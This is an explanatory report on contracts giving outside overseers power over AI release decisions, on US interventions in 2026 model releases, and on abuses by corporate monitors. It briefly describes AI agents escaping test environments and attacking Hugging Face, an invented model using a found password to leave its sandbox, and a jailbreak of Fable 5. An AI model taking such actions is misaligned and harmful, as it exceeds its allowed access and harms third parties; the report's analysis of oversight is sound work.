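# Contracts that give an outside overseer authority over AI developers' release and safety decisions

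## What an oversight contract is and who is party to it

An oversight contract is a written agreement in which a company that trains and releases AI models (the developer) gives an outside person or body (the overseer) defined powers over its safety or release decisions. These powers can range from reading test results to forbidding a model's release until the developer has fixed a stated fault. A usable contract also limits these powers, above all by stating which findings allow the overseer to act, how long its decision lasts and who can overrule it.

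The contracts developers have signed so far give outside assessors access to internal systems and a right to publish, but no public agreement lets an outsider halt a release. The known power to do so belongs to a safety committee within OpenAI's own corporate group. A contract giving an outside overseer that power is therefore still a proposal, though lawyers could draft one today.

### Who decides what when there is no contract

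In an ordinary company, management decides when a product is ready and ships it. The board of directors hires and fires the chief executive and can order management to hold a release, though most boards don't get involved with single products. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few large matters such as a merger, but not on a launch. Creditors have the rights their loan agreements give them, typically to demand early repayment if the company breaks a covenant (a promise such as keeping a minimum amount of cash). Government can do what statutes allow, and in 2026 it was far from clear how much American statutes allowed it to do about a model release. An outside overseer has no authority over these decisions until a signed contract grants it.

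An oversight contract has to coexist with these powers. Management may sign it, but a later board may regret it, shareholders may replace the board, and a lender worried about revenue may care little about the overseer's findings. Some developers, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. This gives the directors more room to accept an overseer, though it doesn't give the overseer any power.

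### To see, to publish, to delay, to stop

An outside overseer can have one of four levels of authority, illustrated here with an invented case. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Monday 1 March. The week before, the developer's overseer reads the test logs and finds that in 6 of 400 runs, the model found a stray password while doing an ordinary coding task and used it to reach a machine outside the test environment. Management has read the same logs, but it blames a badly built test and wants to go ahead with the release.

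If the overseer has only a right to information, it can read the logs, question the engineers and raise its concern with management or the board, but it can't stop the developer from releasing the model on 1 March. The developer can no longer claim afterwards that nobody noticed the problem.

If the overseer also has the power to publish, it can put out a report on, say, 26 February. The model still goes out on 1 March, but customers and regulators now know about the six runs, and a hospital group that was about to buy may decide to wait. Publication has an effect only if other people act on the report. It can also be slow, because the developer usually keeps a redaction right, meaning a right to remove defined kinds of information before the report appears, and an argument over redactions could easily outlast the week.

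A power to delay lets the overseer postpone a release. For example, the overseer calls a 14-day emergency hold, which takes effect at once, and the developer reruns the tests during that time. The hold lapses on 15 March unless a second body extends it. If it lapses, the developer may release the model even if the overseer is still unconvinced.

An overseer with stop authority can forbid a release until the developer meets a condition, such as 2,000 new runs without an escape. However long the developer waits, it cannot release the model without meeting the condition unless it gets an override, which is a decision to proceed despite the objection. The contract should name who has the authority to make that decision.

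*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ability to warn, audit or publish does not amount to control. Control requires identifiable people who can prevent or interrupt an action while that still makes a difference, and the paper finds that at most laboratories an outsider "cannot stop anything". This seems to understate the influence of publication a little, since a developer about to sell shares to the public may fear a damning report more than a two-week delay. But publication works only if someone else acts on it in time, and it cannot reverse some releases, such as when a developer puts a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on the open internet.

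An overseer can also hold the strongest power over the wrong decision. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents escaped their test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The law firm Holland & Knight reports that roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model. A power to stop releases would not have applied to that model. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. The contract's drafter has to choose which of the earlier ones the overseer's power should cover.

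### How a contract differs from a pledge, a policy and a statute

Developers already make safety promises in several forms. These forms differ mostly in who can change the promise and who can act when the developer breaks it.

| Form | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | The company | Nobody directly; a consumer-protection agency might act if the pledge misled the public |
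| Company's own safety policy | The company | Its own board; a regulator, where a statute obliges the company to follow its policy |
| Oversight contract | Developer and overseer together | Either of them, in court or arbitration |
| Statute | The legislature | The agency or official that the statute names, and sometimes private plaintiffs |

In July 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments from seven companies meant to ensure their AI products were safe before release, according to the Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023). A public pledge may have some force. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, relays a suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, could punish a laboratory that breaks one. But the agency would decide whether to sue, and an outside evaluator who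 saw the promise broken could only complain.

A safety policy is usually more detailed than a pledge. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, sets out extra safeguards that the company must introduce as its models reach specified thresholds of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic wrote the policy and can change it, but the law can help enforce such policies. Under California's SB 53, passed in 2025, the state's attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework.

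An oversight contract gives the overseer a right to hold the developer to its promise. The developer cannot withdraw the promise on its own, and if it breaks the promise, the overseer can go to a court or an arbitrator, though it is harder to say what either would order. But the two parties can agree to change or end the contract. A friendly or tired overseer might accept weaker terms, and nobody else need find out unless the contract requires a third party's consent or a public notice. The public, whose safety the contract is meant to protect, normally cannot sue to enforce it because it is not a party.

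Unlike a contract, a statute can bind companies that would never have signed one, and private parties cannot amend it. But a statute is hard to pass. In June 2026, a US federal law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, still existed only in draft. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework appearing alongside a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan.

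### What developers had promised by December 2026

Much of the current interest in outside oversight goes back to 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on the industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents could do. He wanted companies to take adequate time to make models safe and third parties to confirm that they had, but he did not ask companies to halt training.

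The plan has three steps. Under "embedded evaluators", each frontier company would give an outside team, such as the evaluation group METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Under "democratic coordination", companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. "Global coordination" would extend the effort to authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company would do the same.

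Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Embedded evaluators have similar access, but they have only the authority the company has agreed to give them, while a bank supervisor is backed by a regulator's legal powers.

Competition law helps explain why embedded evaluators came first. A pact among rivals to slow down looks much like an agreement to restrict output, which American competition law treats very harshly. Holland & Knight warn that a safety argument would be unlikely to save such a pact if a court saw it as a bare restriction, whereas letting evaluators in requires no coordination with competitors. The same reasoning favours an oversight contract between one developer and one overseer, even one with stop authority, because the developer restrains only itself. The competition question could well return if several rivals gave the same overseer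 the same power on the same terms, and each signed because the others had.

By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily and hoped to formalise these steps over time.

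The US government had meanwhile obtained its own promises in the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six executives signed on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the meeting but did not sign.

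The accord has four layers:

1. Each company runs internal controls on its models during training and deployment, covering areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the risk that a model hacks into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
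4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company deals with what they contain.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. According to the National Law Review, it carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It sets no criteria for who counts as an independent auditor and does not require companies to publish the auditor's findings. Basu (2026) summarized part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

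Of the powers in the four levels, the accord gives its auditor only the power to see. The board committee could hold a release, since boards already have that power, but the accord doesn't specify what the committee must do when the auditor brings it a serious finding.

It also contained no dates. Those came on 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now in place of xAI, which it owns. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House published the outcome that evening in a statement on its Rapid Response 47 account on X. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last commitment is weaker, because the statement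 says only that the companies "will aim to have" a board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The auditors thus arrive a month before the minimum standards are due, and Stan observes that they have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies acknowledged part of the gap, though everything they agreed to remains voluntary. They agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for standards for auditing the controls, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), a Brazilian report on the statement.

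### Why sign before there is a law

The simplest argument for a contract is speed, since a developer and an overseer could sign one next month. Amodei made a similar argument for shared standards in a passage that appears in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. "Passing laws can take time", he wrote, so companies should set standards voluntarily while legislators work.

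Another argument is historical. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe three steps. A developer first publishes who in the company can say no, then signs a contract that gives an outsider the authority to stop it, and finally a law makes the arrangement binding. They say banking supervision began by agreement among the supervised, and statute made it binding only later. They also examined fifty older mechanisms of control and found that almost all started as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. This is encouraging, but a collection of mechanisms that people still remember will underrepresent agreements that led nowhere. A better reason to expect a contract to help a later law is that it would provide practical experience. Legislators who want to write a stop authority into statute will need to know which triggers were too vague and how long a hold has to last, and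 nobody yet has the experience to tell them.

One objection to these contracts is that they can serve as an excuse for having no law. The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, which commits nobody to doing so. The objection is fair, and it applies more to contracts that only let an outsider inspect the developer's work than to those that can stop a launch. But a company that stops while its rivals carry on may fall behind without making the world any safer, so the developers with the most to lose from stopping have the least reason to sign the second kind.

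A contract binds only those who sign it. The Cato Institute raises this problem about the accord, asking what would happen if a new frontier laboratory appeared tomorrow and ignored it. An oversight contract has the same problem, however strict its terms.

The government is a party only if it signs. The Cato Institute objects that the accord does not define what sanctions officials may impose on a developer or on what grounds, and it cites the export controls that had already affected Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A developer could comply fully with its oversight contract and still face an order from an official who has not agreed to any procedure.

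## How the US government intervened in model releases in 2026 without a fixed procedure

Between April and July 2026, US officials intervened four times in decisions about who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They used a specific legal power only once, and they never published a standard for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release. This was ad hoc intervention, in which an outside authority acts with no triggers, procedure or limits set in advance. But what happened in those months is also an argument for letting somebody act quickly.

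### From a refusal to an executive order

In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company kept it from the public and shared it with selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems first. Later that month it planned to add about 70 companies, bringing the total to roughly 120, and the White House objected because of concerns about security and a shortage of computing power. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* traces the news to the Wall Street Journal and to an official who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was still in talks about adding more parties, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

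The reports mention no statute, written decision or way to appeal, but Anthropic held back anyway. In his AI newsletter post *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the White House had any legal authority over the matter, though he agreed that it would have been unwise to test this. It isn't clear when the refusal ended. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that by 2 July the company and the administration were continuing with Glasswing, which Anthropic had said would bring in 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

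The government's written agreements with developers covered only testing. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, examine their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated similar agreements from 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. Mowshowitz pointed out that none had carried any consequences and that it was unclear whether a model could "fail".

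On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directed officials to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose those partners together. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

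Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that section authorises compulsory licensing of AI models. A White House official later cited it as a ban on such licensing, but its wording is narrower, and section 5(a) preserves the powers that other laws already give to departments. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not rely on it in court if officials kept a model for 45 days.

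### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Ten days later the Commerce Department used its existing power over exports. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use. It had also given a small number of Glasswing partners Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June the department sent Anthropic a directive barring foreign nationals from both models unless it granted a licence. The bar applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

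Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the directive as an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had gone through no interagency review and needed none, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications, so a letter that took a product away from every customer could need fewer approvals than a licence to supply one foreign buyer.

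The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials told the company verbally about a possible jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5. If so, the government had suspended access to Fable 5 over something that cheaper models could already do. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in that result, and the government published no technical analysis with the letter for outsiders to compare with the tests.

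The administration gives a different account, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It says Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Kessler would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had taken the matter to the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

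The government restored access in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex to a new letter, while Fable 5 stayed offline. According to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026), the list covered more than 100 companies and institutions, but it was unclear how officials had chosen them. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew all the controls, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", roughly the danger that the models would reach the wrong people. Customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

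To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also promised the government wider early access to its models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes a set of security commitments as given in exchange for lifting the controls. Anthropic says its list mixes new proposals with work already under way, so it is hard to tell what Lutnick required. The remedy also didn't match Lutnick's order, which restricted foreign nationals, because an American could have used the jailbreak just as well.

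The published accounts describe no appeal. Anthropic objected in public, complied, and negotiated with the department that had issued the letter.

### A request to OpenAI and a list in Washington

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy cited security concerns and asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release. It had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

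The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which is milder than asking for approval. It said the arrangement should not become the long-term default, but that complying was the best path to a broad release within weeks. OpenAI also sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions while CAISI ran more tests. It set the public launch for 9 July, so the restriction lasted 13 days.

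A source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI a green light to launch GPT-5.6. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July quotes a White House official's denial: "No such permission is required or granted". The official added that decisions on timing and scope belonged entirely to the companies. This may well be legally correct for GPT-5.6, since nobody had cited a statute. But it is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's post of 30 June, which said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports. OpenAI had also just seen a competitor lose two products on a Friday evening. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path. A company has little freedom to refuse a request backed by that warning.

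On 17 July CNBC reported that officials were now deciding which companies could use new models from both developers. Quartz (2026) describes a central body, under a programme called Gold Eagle, whose approval a developer would need before bringing partners into a launch. This put the future of Glasswing and of OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, in doubt. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Those sources were anonymous, so the extent of the control is less certain than the existence of Lutnick's letters. If the sources were right, officials had turned the joint choice of partners in the June order into a veto. The reports give no legal basis, selection criteria or end date for this arrangement.

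The administration finished its framework at the start of August and kept it private. An official said the government would not broadcast something merely because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies invited to a briefing could not scan or photograph the document and were essentially relying on memory a month later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026). The framework applied to closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that officials had not clearly defined either term. Various officials would run the reviews, with no single agency in charge. Although the government now had a written procedure, developers that had not been briefed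 could not tell whether it applied to their next model.

### The case for acting quickly

The cyber risk was real. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. In July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version of OpenAI's model. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards, so the result shows why officials might worry about anything that weakened the safeguards, but not that Fable 5 was unsafe as sold. The administration thought a staggered release of GPT-5.6 would let intelligence agencies spot threats before criminals and hostile governments had the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after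 Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

Lutnick's letter also took effect immediately, three days after launch, and no contract then offered that speed. CAISI could test a model but could not block its release, and the voluntary framework was still two months from completion. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. No such process existed in June, so Lutnick's defenders can fairly say that waiting for one would have meant doing nothing. That argument justifies the first few days much better than the eighteenth day, because by then officials had had ample time to write down what they had found and what would satisfy them.

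### Feared abuses and documented ones

Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, set out the main objection in the spring, before the June restrictions. He thought the refusal over Mythos did little harm in itself but set a worrying precedent, because arbitrary, informal decisions favour insiders and can be worse than formal regulation. Mowshowitz added that such decisions make planning impossible and enable "massive corruption". He thought formal review procedures could be good if they were limited to the largest models and hard to abuse. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, criticised the plans as too weak, arguing that a review with no consequences is not meaningful oversight and that a working group designed with the companies under review would lack independence.

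The government's interventions were unpredictable. Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks on testing Fable 5's safeguards, but the product still became unavailable three days after launch. OpenAI learned late that officials wanted a say over individual customers. Paul Lekas, of a software trade association, asked for a formal process, and Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the system "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Khan also spoke of an almost complete moratorium on new releases, but this was an overstatement, since both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were available to the public by 9 July.

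Public evidence shows that officials had the opportunity to favour some companies, but does not show that they did. Officials approved lists of customers without publishing criteria, and only a handful of companies saw the August framework. Smaller laboratories feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. However, the framework left open-weight models out of review, which could just as easily help the companies that make them.

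It is natural to suspect retaliation in Anthropic's case, because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk in March after the company refused to loosen limits on autonomous weapons. The government also restricted OpenAI two weeks after the June directive, which counts against punishment as the whole explanation, though OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order. Mowshowitz predicted corruption, but none of these accounts describes an official trading an approval for a favour. Without published reasons, however, an outsider could not have told an honest decision from a dishonest one.

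Industry representatives told Politico that they were wary of pressing the White House for answers for fear it would impose export controls on them. Most of these accounts are anonymous, but they are plausible. If they are true, the companies best placed to correct a bad rule were keeping quiet about it.

### What a written procedure would have had to supply

A statute or a contract could have answered most of the complaints from both sides. It would have needed at least the following.

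1. A definition of the finding that justifies a stop. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether a narrow jailbreak was enough. Only afterwards did Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others start drafting a common scale. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could use it and how easily they could find it.
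2. Written reasons, with the evidence, delivered to the developer along with the decision or within days of it. Sensitive details could stay confidential.
3. A named decision-maker. Anthropic and OpenAI had to deal with the Commerce Department and several White House offices, and the August framework did not settle on one agency either.
4. A measure that fits the danger. A rule about nationality closed Fable 5 to Americans too, because Anthropic had no practical way to apply it more narrowly.
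5. An expiry date, and conditions that the developer can meet to end the stop sooner. Lutnick's June letters left both to his discretion.
6. A challenge before someone other than the official who ordered the stop.
7. Published criteria for who keeps access in the meantime. Glasswing existed to help defenders repair their software, and for two weeks the directive cut them off from Mythos 5 as well.
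8. Publication of the procedure itself, so that a company can check whether it is covered and outsiders can check whether officials followed it.

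## Abuses by corporate monitors and bank turnaround units

Putting an outsider's powers in writing does not by itself prevent abuse. The officials who held up model releases in 2026 had agreed no procedure with the developers, but the people in four older cases acted under a settlement, a court order or a loan agreement. Two of these cases concern corporate monitors, outsiders whom prosecutors or a court place in a company to check that it reforms. The other two concern bank turnaround units, which take over loans to businesses in trouble. In each case, the terms left something important to somebody's discretion, such as who got the job, what it included or how much it cost.

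### Zimmer and the $52 million monitor

In September 2007 Christopher Christie, then the chief federal prosecutor for New Jersey, chose John Ashcroft to monitor Zimmer Holdings, an Indiana maker of replacement hips and knees. Ashcroft had been US attorney general, and Christie had worked under him. Zimmer was one of four companies that settled charges over alleged kickbacks to doctors through deferred prosecution agreements. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file charges but put them on hold, and may ask a judge to dismiss them if the company keeps its promises. Zimmer promised, among other things, to hire and pay a monitor.

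Hiring Ashcroft's firm as a corporate monitor for 18 months cost between $28 million and $52 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ashcroft* (2008). The firm collected $750,000 a month plus $895 an hour. The monthly fee alone came to $13.5 million, regardless of how much work the firm did. If the firm billed the rest entirely at the hourly rate, the range allowed for about 16,000 to 43,000 hours of work. The top figure seems to have been an estimate rather than a ceiling, since NBC News' *House panel examines U.S. attorneys oversight* gives it as "$52 million or more".

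Zimmer said the proposed fee had "shocked" it, according to Orthopedics This Week's *Christie and Ashcroft*. Christie answered that the monitor's team had brought him "serious revelations" about the company, which needed to be resolved quickly. In an email he said he was "disappointed" by the complaints about fees, and he later told Congress that Zimmer had found the choice of Ashcroft as monitor acceptable. Few companies would press a complaint very hard in Zimmer's position, since it was complaining to the official who had picked the monitor and whose office would judge whether it had kept its agreement.

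Ashcroft told a House subcommittee in March 2008 that there was no conflict of interest, nor even the appearance of one. Sánchez, who chaired the subcommittee, said in *Chairwoman's Opening Statement at Oversight Hearing on Deferred Prosecution Corporate Settlement Guidelines* that the arrangement looked to her like a "backroom, sweetheart deal". None of these accounts shows that Christie gained personally or that Ashcroft's team did the work badly. But Christie had given Ashcroft, his former boss, a very lucrative job without competitive bidding, and this broke no rule on selection. Until that month, individual prosecutors chose and used monitors without any formal guidance from the Justice Department, according to Mondaq (2008).

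### What the Justice Department changed

The Justice Department issued the guidance on the eve of the hearing where Ashcroft was due to testify, according to WilmerHale's *Department of Justice Issues Guidance Regarding the Selection and Use of Monitors* (2008). The guidance, *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements* (Morford, 2008), set out nine principles for federal prosecutors. Craig Morford was then the department's acting second-in-command.

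The main change was to how monitors were selected. A chief prosecutor could no longer choose, accept or veto a monitor alone. Each office had to form a committee that included its ethics adviser, and the deputy attorney general's office had to approve the committee's choice. Where practicable, the parties were to consider at least three qualified candidates. The government should also get the company's promise not to employ the monitor for at least a year after the monitorship ended, because a monitor who hopes to be hired may be slow to report new misconduct.

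Morford also said that a monitor's duties should be no broader than necessary to reduce the risk that the misconduct happens again, and that they do not include investigating past misconduct. The company may reject a recommendation, but the company or the monitor should then report the refusal and the company's reasons to the government, which can consider the refusal when it decides whether the company has kept its agreement. An oversight contract without stop authority could borrow this rule. The developer would still make the decision, but any refusal to follow the overseer's recommendation would be reported along with the developer's reasons.

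The memorandum did not cap fees, which had caused most of the outrage over Zimmer. It said only that keeping the monitor's job focused may help keep the expense in proportion. It also gave a company nobody to turn to in a dispute with its monitor. And because the memorandum was internal guidance that created no enforceable rights, a company could not have relied on it in court if a prosecutor ignored it.

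Some company officials told Congress' auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO 2009), that they had little leverage over the amount and scope of their monitors' work and wanted the Justice Department's help. Eileen Larence, a GAO director, told Compliance Week that companies with such concerns did not know what part the department could play in settling them. GAO recommended that every agreement explain the department's role, and in 2010 the department amended Morford's memorandum. These complaints don't prove that the monitors overreached, since companies have their own reasons to want less monitoring. But an agreement is badly drafted if it leaves a company unsure where to take a complaint, even an unjustified one.

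Rules on cost came much later, on 12 May 2025, when the department's Criminal Division issued new standards. The division's head, Matthew Galeotti, set them out in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, which built on Morford's standards. Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025) lists limits on costs and budgets among the most notable changes, along with compulsory regular meetings between the company, the monitor and the division. Darden, Ridings and colleagues explain that prosecutors should now impose a monitor only when necessary and never as a punishment. Anti-Corruption Report's *Assessing the Criminal Division's 2025 Take on Compliance Monitors* quotes Galeotti's justification for the change, that monitors can "impose significant expense, stray from their core mission, and unduly interfere with business".

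These rules address the companies' complaints, and a drafter should borrow them with some care. A cap protects a developer from an overseer who invents work, but it could also leave the overseer without money when a dangerous model is ready, unless the contract sets aside a reserve.

### Apple's e-books monitor

Morford's principles applied only to criminal matters, so they did not cover the best-known dispute of the following decade. In 2013 a federal judge found that Apple had helped five publishers conspire to raise e-book prices. She ordered the company to adopt new antitrust policies and training, and provided for a monitor to evaluate them. The Second Circuit's appeal judgment, *United States v. Apple Inc.; Texas v. Apple Inc.* (2015), describes in detail what followed.

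The plaintiffs (the Justice Department and a large group of states) proposed the candidates. Apple could object to a candidate but could not propose its own without the plaintiffs' agreement. On 16 October the judge appointed Michael Bromwich, a lawyer who had monitored other organisations with their consent.

Apple and Bromwich immediately disagreed about when his work should begin. The order told Bromwich to assess Apple's policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment. Apple took this to mean he had little to do until January. Bromwich had gathered from private conversations with the judge that he should start quickly, and within six days he asked to interview members of Apple's board. When Apple's lawyers resisted, he wrote to Tim Cook, the chief executive, and to the directors, urging them to deal with him without going through outside lawyers.

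Apple and Bromwich also disagreed about his fees. Bromwich proposed to charge $1,265 an hour, which included a 15 percent administrative fee, and $1,025 an hour for a second lawyer, whom he needed because he did not know antitrust law. He billed $138,432 in his first two weeks. When Apple called the rate unreasonable, he replied that the monitor set the fees and the plaintiffs approved them, so Apple had no say.

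Apple asked the judge to disqualify Bromwich, and she refused. In May 2015 the appeal court upheld her decision because the evidence before her did not require his removal. It also said that any replacement would have the same financial interest in being paid. But Judge Dennis Jacobs, who wrote the opinion, criticized the arrangement. Apple's opponents approved the pay of the person who would report on Apple. An hourly fee could look like a reason to start early, demand more interviews and prolong the job, and Apple could complain only by threatening the income of someone who acted for the court. Jacobs called this "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances". He also found it remarkable that Bromwich had submitted a sworn statement as part of the plaintiffs' case against Apple's request for a pause.

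Much of the fight over scope was avoidable. In February 2014 an earlier panel of the same court recorded that the plaintiffs by then agreed the monitor could assess whether Apple had suitable compliance programmes and how it explained them to staff, but could not investigate whether staff were obeying the law. The original order could have said this in about one sentence, and leaving it out contributed to nearly four months of hostile letters and motions.

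Apple had a way to appeal. Judge Jesse Furman noted in a separate opinion that the order let Apple raise any objection with the plaintiffs within ten days and then take it to the presiding judge. Apple mostly didn't do this. It brought her its argument about the 90 days when they had nearly run out, and by Furman's account it let grievances accumulate and then surprised her with all of them at once. When the monitor's fee finally went to a mediator, the rate was reduced to $1,000. A developer that wanted to discredit its overseer could save up complaints in the same way, so the contract should make an objection lapse if the developer doesn't raise it promptly.

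The Department of Justice has since changed how it chooses monitors in antitrust cases. Under its current guidance for the Antitrust Division, the company proposes three candidates and certifies that it will not employ the monitor.

### The Royal Bank of Scotland's restructuring group

A lender can gain more control over a struggling borrower than any monitor has over a company. When a business breaks a covenant or misses a repayment, the loan agreement typically lets the bank charge more, cut the overdraft or demand that the business sell assets. The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) moved such customers to its Global Restructuring Group, which aimed both to restore businesses to health and to contribute to the bank's profits. In November 2013 the businessman Lawrence Tomlinson published a report alleging that the group was pushing sound businesses into financial distress for the bank's benefit.

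The UK's Financial Conduct Authority appointed a consultancy, Promontory, to investigate, and reported the results in *A report on an independent review of Royal Bank of Scotland Group's treatment...* (2017). Promontory examined 207 customers who entered the bank's turnaround unit between 2008 and 2013. Of these, 178 formed a representative sample of smaller businesses, and the other 29 had contacted Tomlinson. A typical case filled about ten binders. For each case, the reviewers asked whether the business was clearly beyond saving, whether the bank had acted inappropriately and, if so, whether this had probably caused serious financial distress beyond what the business would have suffered anyway.

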